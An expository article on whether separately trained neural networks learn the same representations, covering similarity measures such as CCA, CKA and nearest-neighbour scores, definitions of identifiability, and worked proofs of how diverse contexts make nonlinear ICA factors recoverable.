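# How the variety of contexts in training data determines whether separately trained models learn the same representations

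## What it means for two models to learn the same representation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same examples from different random starts, end with different weights and usually about the same accuracy. In work on representational similarity and identifiability, researchers have studied whether such networks also process the examples in the same way internally. They often find more agreement than the random starts would suggest. One explanation is that examples drawn from enough different circumstances may leave only one way to represent them, apart from trivial changes. Testing this explanation requires definitions of both "same" and "different circumstances".

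### Layers, embeddings and outputs

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another list, in which each number is the activation of one neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, writes a chain of L layers as f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it computes for that input. The representations of n inputs at a layer of d neurons form a matrix with n rows, one per input, and d columns.

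In a classifier or a language model the last two steps have names of their own. The layer before the output computes a vector f(x) for the input x, the embedding. The output layer holds one vector g(y) for each possible answer y, the unembedding. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the score of that answer, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum over all answers y′.

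An image classifier's answers are the classes, and a language model's are tokens, the words and word fragments that could come next.

The outputs of two classifiers are easy to compare because corresponding outputs have the same meaning, such as "dog" for the third output in both networks. Hidden neurons have no such labels. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes how the representation looks but not the function the network computes. Equal outputs therefore do not imply equal representations. But Klabunde and colleagues note that when outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

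### Grades of sameness

Some differences between networks are trivial, such as the order of their neurons, so a claim that two representations are "the same" depends on which differences are ignored. Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs. Four grades of sameness matter for what follows.

- *Identical.* Y = X, neuron by neuron. Separate training runs have no reason to reach this, since the order of the neurons is arbitrary.
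- *Equal up to reordering and rescaling.* Each coordinate of one representation is a multiple of some coordinate of the other. A neuron that responds to redness in one network then has a counterpart in the other.
- *Equal up to an invertible linear map.* Y = XA for some invertible matrix A, so every coordinate of one is a weighted sum of coordinates of the other. A direction that encodes redness in one network still has a matching direction in the other, but there may be no matching neuron.
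- *Sharing only local neighbourhoods.* The inputs that lie closest to a given input are the same in both representations, whatever happens to the distances.

Rotations and reflections form an intermediate class. These linear maps preserve all distances and angles, and they include every reordering of neurons. The second grade also has a looser form, in which each coordinate may be transformed by its own invertible function instead of being multiplied by a constant.

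The argument for the third grade, lenient as it looks, is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. If a layer's activations change from X to XA, and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept this but argue that comparisons should not ignore linear maps. Gradient descent, the usual training method, depends on the scale of the activations in each direction, and they found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar directions of large activation. A comparison that ignores scale misses this similarity. I think both points are right, but the first is about what a network can compute and the second is about what training tends to produce.

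### Three scores and one small example

Researchers rarely find exact equality of any grade, so they measure similarity with scores between 0 and 1. The first two scores below are computed after subtracting the mean of each column of X and Y from that column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on until it has p correlations, where p is the smaller of the two numbers of neurons. A common summary is the mean:

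CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p.

Any invertible linear map leaves this value unchanged, because the weighted sums can absorb it.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares, in its linear form, two tables of inner products, one per network, each listing how similar every pair of inputs is. The formula simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotation and overall scale do not affect it. A stretch along one direction does.

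The mutual nearest-neighbour score is a local measure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used it to argue that capable models are converging on one representation. For each input i, take the set N_X(i) of its k nearest neighbours in the first representation and N_Y(i) in the second, and average the shared fraction:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

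Four points are enough to make the three scores differ. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents four inputs as (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), the corners of a tall rectangle. A second network has the same representation except that its first coordinate is four times as large, which gives (4, 2), (4, −2), (−4, 2) and (−4, −2). This stretch is an invertible linear map. The first coordinates of the two networks correlate perfectly, as do the second coordinates, so CCA is 1.

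For CKA, all three matrix products are diagonal. XᵀX has 4 and 16 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 64 and 16, and YᵀX has 16 and 16. The numerator is 16² + 16² = 512 and the denominator is √272 × √4352 = 1088, so CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47. The drop occurs because four fifths of the total variance is in the second coordinate for the first network but in the first coordinate for the second network.

The stretch also changes the nearest neighbour of every corner. For example, the nearest neighbour of (1, 2) is (−1, 2), at distance 2. The stretch moves these points to (4, 2) and (−4, 2), which are 8 apart, so the nearest neighbour of (4, 2) is now (4, −2), at distance 4.

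| First coordinate multiplied by | CCA | CKA | Neighbour score, k = 1 | Neighbour score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows that the four grades do not form a single order from weakest to strongest. Two representations can be equal up to a linear map and share no nearest neighbours, and a nonlinear distortion can preserve every neighbour set even when no linear map relates the two representations. Agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on neighbours, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) stress in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that agreement on neighbours does not guarantee agreement on distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, have since worked out a partial order of such criteria, with agreement on all distances at the top and neighbour sets near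 the bottom. They argue that several recent studies of the same pretrained models reached opposite conclusions because each tested a different criterion.

The scores also have defects unrelated to grades. CCA, like any score unaffected by linear maps, cannot tell good matches from bad when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score then gives the same value for every representation of full rank. CKA has a chance level above zero. Gröger and colleagues show that for two unrelated representations with d neurons and n inputs, this level grows roughly as d/n, which makes wide networks look alike. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), usually much smaller. That score depends heavily on k, as the table shows, and also on the number of inputs, as Koepke and colleagues (2026) show in *Back into Plato's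 Cave*. With k fixed, adding inputs makes the k nearest lie closer, so the score tests agreement at a finer scale.

The choice of similarity measure matters in practice, as a test by Kornblith and colleagues shows. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should presumably be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time and mean CCA 1.4% of the time. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the gap disappeared and all the measures did reasonably well.

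Several of the theorems about context diversity guarantee agreement only up to a linear map, so CCA rather than CKA is the right score for testing them, given enough inputs. As the rectangle example shows, a CKA of 0.47 would not be evidence against such a theorem.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Identifiability concerns all the networks that training could produce, whereas a score compares two particular networks. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of identifiability that earlier work often treated as one.

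*Statistical identifiability* concerns consistency. Take all parameter settings θ that minimise the expected loss, the average error over the whole data distribution, and let f_θ be the representation that θ produces. Fix a class H of maps to disregard, for example the invertible linear maps, and a tolerance ε. The representation is statistically identifiable, up to H and ε, if for any two minimisers θ and θ′ some map h in H satisfies

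‖f_θ − h ∘ f_θ′‖ ≤ ε,

where the norm is the largest gap over inputs, leaving aside a set of probability zero. With ε = 0 this is exact identifiability. (Nelson and colleagues introduced the tolerance because exact agreement is unrealistic for trained networks, and they prove a theorem about near-agreement in inner layers.)

*Structural identifiability* means that every minimiser f_θ recovers the true hidden factors u that are assumed to have generated the data, so that ‖h ∘ f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε for some h in H. For a picture, these factors might be the position and colour of an object.

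Exact structural identifiability implies exact statistical identifiability. If a map h turns one run's representation into u and a map h′ does so for another run, then applying h′ followed by the inverse of h turns the second representation into the first. The converse does not hold. Suppose two hidden factors are the size and the brightness of an object, and every training run learns one coordinate for their sum and one for their difference. The runs agree perfectly, but no single coordinate is size or brightness. This still counts as recovering the factors if H contains all linear maps, since a linear map undoes the mixture, but not if H contains only reorderings and rescalings. Most evidence on large models concerns agreement between models, which cannot by itself establish that they have learned the true factors.

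Nelson and colleagues also measured how closely the representations of real pairs of models match. For pairs with the same architecture, loss and training data, they fitted the best map from each class and reported the average remaining error as a fraction of the width of the representation space. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small public language model, the error was 0.219 when the map could only permute coordinates, 0.150 when it could rotate them (with an overall change of scale), and 0.131 for a general linear map. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Some decline is automatic because each class of maps contains the one before. But most of the improvement comes from allowing rotation, so much of the disagreement between neurons is due to the choice of coordinates. Some error remains even with the best linear map.

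Both definitions assume that training on unlimited data reaches a minimum of the expected loss, which real runs may not do. If two trained models differ, the data may allow two solutions, or one of the runs may not have reached a minimum.

### What counts as a context

The "different circumstances" in the data explanation are contexts. Three lines of work use this idea in different ways, but in all of them a context accompanies each observation and either shifts the observation's distribution or determines what the model must predict from it.

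In nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), researchers try to recover independent hidden factors s₁, …, sₙ from observations x = f(s), where the mixing function f is unknown. The context is an auxiliary variable u, which is observed along with x and changes the distributions of the factors. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, require the factors to be independent of one another once u is known. In a recording of brain activity, u could be the number of the time segment, since signals are stronger in some segments than in others. It could also be the recent past of the signal, a class label, or the sound that goes with an image. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, add the case where u is a second view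 of the same item. In related work, the contexts are called environments, such as hospitals or laboratories, and each has its own distribution.

For classifiers and language models, the context is a label or prediction target, such as the class of a picture or the next token. *Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalises this to any variable A that has a joint distribution with the input. Such contexts include labels, randomly altered copies of the input (crops or masked versions), graphs that link similar inputs, and the features of an already trained "teacher" model. People who work with language models use "context" for the text the model reads, but here that text is the input.

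In the third sense, a context is a whole training task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to define seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The models saw only city codes and answers, never the coordinates. All seven tasks depend on the same hidden map, but a representation adequate for one task may not be adequate for another. Huh and colleagues state the general expectation that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.

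### Diversity and sample size

In all three senses, context diversity is the number of independent ways in which the contexts vary, which is different from the amount of data. If a recording is divided into ten time segments of a thousand measurements each, doubling the sampling rate doubles the number of samples but still leaves ten contexts. The theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues assumes unlimited data and, separately, that u takes at least 2n + 1 values whose effects on the n factors differ in linearly independent ways, a condition they call the Assumption of Variability. Unlimited data from a single segment would satisfy only the first assumption.

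Counting contexts can also mislead, because an additional context may not constrain the representation any further. For example, a task that asks for the distance between two cities in miles adds no constraint beyond a task that asks for it in kilometres. Similarly, ten segments with identical statistics constrain the representation no more than one does.

Outside controlled experiments, the amount of training data and its diversity usually grow together. Doubling a web corpus tends to add new subjects, languages and styles, so a comparison between models trained on less and more text changes both at once. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Position*, a paper on the gap between identifiability theory and practice, and leave open whether a larger dataset helps in itself or only because it is more diverse. They also leave open whether the number of training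 tasks matters in itself or is a proxy for diversity in the ICA sense. Park attributes the agreement between multi-task models in the city world to task diversity, beyond the effect of data quantity.

The data explanation then raises two questions. The first is how diverse the contexts in the training data must be before separately trained models agree, and up to which class of maps. The second is what happens to that agreement under narrow fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on data from one task, topic or behaviour. Answering the first does not settle the second, because fine-tuning starts from the weights that broad training produced. Many representations would be compatible with the narrow data alone, but which one the fine-tuned model ends up with may depend heavily on how far it moves from those weights.

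## How changes of context remove the ambiguity in nonlinear ICA

Nonlinear ICA theory assumes that the unknown mixing function f in x = f(s) is smooth and invertible, and that there are as many observed variables as hidden factors. Some ambiguity remains even then, because the factors have no natural order, and because replacing a factor with, say, its cube and adjusting f to compensate would produce the same data. The goal is therefore to recover the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

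### Why one context is not enough

The simplest failure involves two factors with standard Gaussian distributions. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation of the plane leaves it unchanged. Turning the plane by 45 degrees, for example, gives

s₁′ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and s₂′ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

and these are again independent standard Gaussians. A mixing function that first rotates s′ back to s and then applies f produces exactly the same data as the true one. Two training runs could settle on two different angles, and more data from the same distribution would not favour either.

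If f is linear, ordinary linear ICA can recover the factors up to order and scale, provided at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain why in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. The covariances of n observed variables give n(n + 1)/2 numbers, too few to determine the n² entries of a mixing matrix, and a Gaussian distribution with mean zero contains no further information. Non-Gaussian distributions contain more information than their covariances, and linear ICA uses it to recover the factors.

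This remedy fails when f is nonlinear, because a function of one variable can turn any continuous distribution into a Gaussian one. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, describe a counterexample that converts each factor to a Gaussian, rotates the pair, and converts back. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, this procedure with a 45-degree rotation moves the point (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are still uniform and independent, but each is a mixture of both original factors.

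An older construction, by the French statistician Georges Darmois in the 1950s, goes further. Take any two observed variables, such as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and define

z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Here z₁ is the rank of the first pixel's brightness among all images, and z₂ is the rank of the second pixel's brightness among images with the same first pixel. Whatever the first pixel is, z₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ are independent. The first pixel can therefore pass as a hidden factor for any data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) call this absurd in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. The same construction works after any invertible change of coordinates, so a great many functions of the data could pass as factors. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*,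 Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing functions are limited, and showed how to construct families of them.

The problem also arises in practice. Variational autoencoders, a common type of generative network, usually start from Gaussian factors, so they have the rotation problem as well as the Darmois one. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka cite a large empirical study of methods that try to separate hidden factors in this way, which found that results varied substantially with the random seed.

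One way to remove the ambiguity is to restrict f. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, prove that the factors are recoverable from a single context if each factor influences only some of the observations, in a pattern sparse enough to distinguish the factors. The other way is to let the distribution of the factors change instead. All the counterexamples above assume independent samples from one fixed distribution.

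### Two covariance matrices

The linear case shows how a change of context removes the rotation. Let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, so that the mixing matrix, written row by row, is A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The factors are Gaussian with mean zero. In context 1 both have variance 1, and the covariance matrix of the observations is

C₁ = AAᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

Other matrices give the same covariances, such as B = [[√2, 0], [1/√2, 1/√2]], which is A times a 45-degree rotation. Under A, the observation x₂ consists of a single factor and x₁ mixes two, whereas under B, x₁ consists of a single factor and x₂ mixes two. Data from context 1 cannot be used to tell which matrix is correct.

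In context 2 the variance of s₁ rises to 4 while that of s₂ stays at 1. The covariance matrix becomes C₂ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying it by the inverse of the first gives

C₂C₁⁻¹ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]] · [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] = [[4, −3], [0, 1]].

The eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning, are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the columns of A. They match because C₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and C₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are the diagonal matrices of factor variances, so C₂C₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹. The eigenvalues, 4 and 1, are the ratios by which the two variances changed.

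The false matrix B fails in context 2. The factors it implies are uncorrelated in context 1, but in context 2 they have variances of 2.5 and a covariance of −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. The factors must be independent in every context, so each additional context adds its own constraints.

Now suppose that in context 2 both variances rise to 4. Then C₂ = 4C₁, the product is four times the identity matrix, and every direction is an eigenvector. The factors implied by B remain uncorrelated, so the second context does nothing to reduce the ambiguity. A change of context helps only if it changes the factors differently from one another.

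*Blind source separation of non-stationary sources using second-order statistics* gives the general version for the linear problem. Covariances alone leave a rotation-like ambiguity when the sources are stationary, but they identify the sources uniquely when the sources' power varies over time, as it does in speech. In *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, Parra and Sajda (2003) turned the eigenvector calculation into a two-line program and tried it on mixtures of speech and on recordings of brain activity. They warn that the method is not robust to estimation errors. This matters for the notion of diversity because the theory would still apply if the variances had changed by factors of 1.1 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, but a small error in the covariances could then turn the eigenvectors a long way.

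### Time-contrastive learning

A nonlinear f has no columns to recover, and covariances no longer describe how it transforms the factors. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) instead uses whole probability densities, which an ordinary classifier can compare.

They cut a time series into T segments, label each data point x with its segment number, and train a network to predict the label from x alone. The network computes a vector h(x) of n features, and a softmax layer on top gives segment τ the score w_τ·h(x) + b_τ. After training, they discard the softmax layer and keep h. It is surprising that h should find the independent factors, since the training objective does not involve them.

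The proof assumes that the density of each factor changes between segments in one particular way:

log pτ(sᵢ) = λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ).

The function q is the same in all segments, λᵢ(τ) scales q for factor i in segment τ, and Zᵢ(τ) makes the density integrate to 1. If q(s) = −s²/2, the factor is Gaussian with variance 1/λᵢ(τ), as in the example with two covariance matrices.

A perfect classifier, trained on unlimited data with segments of equal length, has scores equal to the log-ratios of the densities:

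w_τ·h(x) + b_τ = log pτ(x) − log p₁(x).

The density of x follows from that of s by a change of variables,

log pτ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) − log Z(τ) + log |det J(x)|,

where Z(τ) is the product of the Zᵢ(τ) and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f⁻¹. The last term contains all the complications of the unknown mixing function. But f is the same in every segment, so subtracting the equation for segment 1 removes this term and leaves

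Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) = w_τ·h(x) + β_τ,

where β_τ collects the constants. There is one such equation per segment. Together they read L q(s) = W h(x) + β, where L is the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1), with one row per segment and one column per factor. If L has rank n, the system has a solution for q(s):

q(s) = M h(x) + d,

with an invertible matrix M and a constant vector d. The learned features are therefore the values q(s₁), …, q(sₙ) up to an invertible linear map and a shift. This holds for every run that reaches the optimum, so the features of two such runs also differ only by a linear map and a shift, and their CCA would be 1.

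The rank condition serves the same purpose as unequal variance ratios in the linear example. Since the row of L for segment 1 is zero, L needs at least n + 1 segments to reach rank n. With two segments whose Gaussian variances are (1, 1) and (4, 1), the only nonzero row is (−3/4, 0), so the rank is 1. These two contexts are enough to solve the linear problem but too few for this theorem. A third segment with variances (1, 4) adds the row (0, −3/4) and raises the rank to 2.

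Hyvärinen and Morioka remove the matrix M by running linear ICA on the features, which works because the values q(sᵢ) are never Gaussian in their model. Linear ICA also needs the factors to be independent in the pooled data. They are independent within each segment, but may not be over the whole recording, for instance if two factors are strong in the same segments. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka therefore state the result for a growing number of segments whose distributions vary at random. Running linear ICA on one long segment would also avoid the problem in principle. Linear ICA does not remove the function q, so when q is a square or an absolute value, the features lack the sign of each factor. The sign is recoverable in theory, because x determines s, but Hyvärinen and Morioka expect the method in their proof to be very difficult to implement.

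In tests on artificial data with 20 factors mixed by a random neural network, the procedure recovered the values q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, whereas a linear method, a kernel method and an autoencoder all failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with deeper mixing networks. Every segment had 512 points, so more segments also meant more data, and the improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that diversity helps.

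They also applied it to magnetic recordings of brain activity in nine resting volunteers, split into 12.5-second segments. In other sessions, the volunteers received a sound, a picture, a touch or no stimulus, and a simple classifier identified which one more accurately from the learned features than from the comparison methods' features. Because the true factors of brain activity are unknown, this result is evidence that the features are useful, but not that they are identifiable.

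### The theorem for general contexts

Time-contrastive learning assumes a particular family of densities. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner dropped that assumption. In their model the log-density of the factors only has to split into one term per factor once the auxiliary variable u is known:

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u).

The functions qᵢ are now arbitrary apart from being smooth. The factors need not be independent when all contexts are pooled.

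The training task changes too. One data set consists of true pairs (x, u). The other consists of pairs (x, u*), in which a random shuffle has replaced each context with one from elsewhere in the data, such as a brain measurement with the wrong time segment. A classifier learns to tell the true pairs from the shuffled ones. Its score must have the form

r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u),

so that each feature interacts with the context separately. Since x and u have the same individual distributions in both data sets, only the link between them can help the classifier, and that link runs through the factors.

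With unlimited data the best score is log p(x | u) − log p(x). The derivatives of the mixing function cancel as before, which leaves

Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u) − log p(s).

The theorem states that the features hᵢ(x) then equal the factors up to order and an invertible function of each, with no linear map left over. Its central condition is the Assumption of Variability. For each context, collect the first and second derivatives of the log-densities with respect to the factors in a vector of length 2n:

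w(s, u) = (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″).

At every point s, there must be 2n + 1 contexts u₀, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n differences w(s, uⱼ) − w(s, u₀) are linearly independent.

The number 2n comes from the chain rule. Write y = h(x) for the learned features and s = v(y) for the function that turns them into the true factors. The aim is to show that each vᵢ depends on only one coordinate of y. Differentiate the equation above with respect to two different coordinates, yⱼ and yₖ. The left side vanishes, because none of its terms contains both. The right side gives

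Σᵢ [qᵢ″ aᵢ + qᵢ′ bᵢ] = c,

where aᵢ = (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) and bᵢ = ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ. The term c comes from log p(s) and does not depend on the context.

At a fixed point this is a linear equation in 2n unknowns, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. The unknowns describe how the learned features relate to the factors, so they are the same in all contexts. The coefficients are the entries of w(s, u), which change with the context, so each context gives a new equation for the same unknowns. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the other 2n eliminates c and leaves 2n equations with zero on the right-hand side. If their coefficient vectors are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. In particular, aᵢ = 0 for every pair of coordinates, so no factor depends on two features at once. Smoothness and invertibility also prevent a factor from depending on different features in different parts of the space.

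The following five contexts satisfy the condition for two Gaussian factors. In context u₀, both factors have mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the other four contexts changes a different one of these two means and two variances.

| Context | Change from u₀ | w(s, u) − w(s, u₀) |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | mean of s₁ becomes 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| u₂ | variance of s₁ becomes 4 | (¾s₁, 0, ¾, 0) |
| u₃ | mean of s₂ becomes 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
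| u₄ | variance of s₂ becomes 4 | (0, ¾s₂, 0, ¾) |

The four vectors are linearly independent at every point s. Each factor needs two kinds of change, one that can alter only its first derivative and one that also alters its second.

### When the context acts through one statistic

If the contexts change only the variances, a Gaussian factor with variance 1/λᵢ(u) has a log-density whose first derivative is −λᵢ(u)sᵢ and whose second is −λᵢ(u). Both are proportional to λᵢ(u), so they cannot vary separately. The differences between contexts therefore span at most n dimensions, however many contexts there are, so 2n of them cannot be linearly independent.

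Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove this for every model in which the context acts through a single statistic per factor, meaning that

log p(sᵢ | u) = log Qᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(u) q̃ᵢ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u).

The density Qᵢ is a fixed baseline, and the context affects the distribution only through the number λᵢ(u), which multiplies the statistic q̃ᵢ. The model behind time-contrastive learning has this form. A separate theorem for such models needs only n + 1 contexts with linearly independent changes in the λᵢ, but its guarantee is weaker because the features match the statistics q̃ᵢ(sᵢ) only up to a linear map.

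Whether anything can remove that linear map depends on the statistic. If only the variances of Gaussian factors change, the statistics are the squares of the factors, which are not Gaussian, so linear ICA can separate them. If only the means change, more contexts of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. For example, if every factor has variance 1 in all contexts and a mean that depends on u, rotating the factors by any angle again gives independent Gaussians with variance 1 and means that depend on u. The rotated factors therefore satisfy the model exactly as well as the true ones. Only a further assumption could rule them out, such as that the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian in the pooled data.

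With two or more statistics per factor, the Assumption of Variability holds for almost any choice of contexts if the λ values vary independently of one another and the derivatives of the statistics are not proportional. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner remark that this still excludes Gaussian factors whose mean and variance both change, but that appears to be a mistake. The statistics are then s and s², and their first and second derivatives, (1, 0) and (2s, 2), are never proportional. The table gives an explicit example in which the condition holds.

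Time series show that the kind of change can matter more than the number of contexts. Take the previous observation x(t − 1) as the context, and let each factor follow

sᵢ(t) = rᵢ(sᵢ(t − 1)) + noise.

The context is continuous and takes infinitely many values, but the Assumption of Variability still fails if rᵢ is linear and the noise is Gaussian, because the past then shifts only the mean of the present. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, such factors are separable only if their autocorrelations differ. If rᵢ is nonlinear or the noise is not Gaussian, the factors are identifiable even if their autocorrelations are the same.

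### The demanding assumptions

Like the definitions of identifiability, the theorems assume unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum. They also assume a network that can represent any function. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, the error with finite data depends on the sample size and on the complexity and smoothness of the function that undoes the mixing. If an experiment fails to recover the factors, that is therefore weak evidence that the contexts were too few.

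Invertibility is a strong assumption, because it requires the observations to retain everything about the factors. A photograph in which one object hides another violates it, because no function of the image returns the colour of the hidden object. The 2019 theorem also requires the learned features h to be an invertible function of x. This requirement may be needed only for the proof. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner did not enforce it in their simulations, and with five factors and position on a grid as the context, their method still recovered the factors about as well as time-contrastive learning did.

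The mixing function must also be the same in all contexts, or its derivatives would not cancel. Hyvärinen and Morioka had a version of this problem with the brain recordings. When they trained one classifier to distinguish the segments of all volunteers and sessions, the network mainly learned measurement artefacts that differed between sessions, so they gave each session its own output layer and shared only the feature network. Contexts that differ greatly can therefore harm learning if they differ in how the data came about rather than in the factors.

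Conditional independence is probably the hardest assumption to defend for natural data. It fails if two factors remain correlated inside each context, as people's height and weight might within every country. It also limits what can serve as a context. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give the example x₁ = s₁ + s₂, with x₁ itself as the auxiliary variable u. Once u is known, s₁ = u − s₂, so each factor determines the other. If a function of x could remove the ambiguity, it would contradict the Darmois construction, since anyone can compute such a function from data that leave the factors ambiguous. The context must contain information from outside x, such as a record of which experimental treatment a sample received. A label that annotators assign by looking at the picture is a more doubtful case, although the theorem allows class labels in general.

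Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, call these assumptions strong and replace the observed u with a second measurement of the same factors, for example from another brain-imaging instrument. Their classifier distinguishes pairs of measurements that belong together from mismatched pairs. The factors can then be independent without conditioning on anything. In exchange, at least one of the measurements must be noisy, the noise must affect each factor separately, and the distribution of the noisy version must vary enough with the true value. This last condition closely resembles the Assumption of Variability.

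## How many contexts are enough

Although 2n + 1 contexts identify n conditionally independent factors, other theorems give different counts because they use different assumptions or recover less. For ten factors, these counts range from three contexts to several hundred. In some of these theorems, the contexts are *domains*, another name for environments. In others, each context is an *intervention*, an experiment that changes chosen factors, for example by switching off particular genes in a cell.

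| Main assumptions | Contexts | n = 10 | What the theorem recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors independent given the context, nonlinear mixing | 2n + 1 | 21 | Each factor, up to order and an invertible function |
| The same, with k known statistics per factor | nk + 1 | 11 if k = 1, 21 if k = 2 | The statistics up to a linear map, and often each factor |
| The same as the first row, but only m factors change between contexts | m + 1 | 4 if m = 3 | The changing factors as a group |
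| Causally linked factors, linear mixing, one target per intervention | about n | about 10 | Each factor up to order and scale, and the causal graph |
| The same, with several targets per intervention | about log n | 5, plus data without interventions | Each factor up to order and scale, and the causal graph |
| n observed variables, nonlinear causal links, Gaussian noise | 3 | 3 | The causal graph only |
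| Factors with any dependence, linear mixing, contexts that rescale the factors | "n + 3 choose 4" | 715 | Each factor up to order, scale and sign |

The theorems in the table recover different things, so a theorem that needs fewer contexts is not necessarily stronger. Most of the counts are derived in the same way as 2n + 1, by requiring one independent equation for each unknown and often adding one more context as a baseline.

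### Known statistics and groups of factors

An ordinary variational autoencoder assumes the same distribution of hidden factors for all data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, introduced an identifiable version, the iVAE, in which this distribution depends on the auxiliary variable u:

log p(sᵢ | u) = log Qᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(sᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u).

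This is the model behind time-contrastive learning, but with k statistics per factor instead of one. A Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change has k = 2.

Subtracting the baseline context again leaves one linear equation per context, now in the nk values Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ). The theorem therefore requires nk + 1 contexts for which the differences λ(u) − λ(u₀) form an invertible matrix. Any two models that fit the data perfectly then have the same statistics up to an invertible linear map and a shift. With two or more statistics per factor, some smoothness conditions guarantee that the linear map does not mix different factors. With one statistic per factor, the same conclusion requires a non-monotonic statistic, such as s². The theorem also allows more observed variables than factors and additive noise with a known distribution.

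For k = 5 and n = 10, the formula gives 51 contexts. The general theorem, which assumes no particular family of densities, would typically need only 21 for the same factors. Both numbers are sufficient conditions, and the higher one is due more to the method of proof than to the difficulty of the problem.

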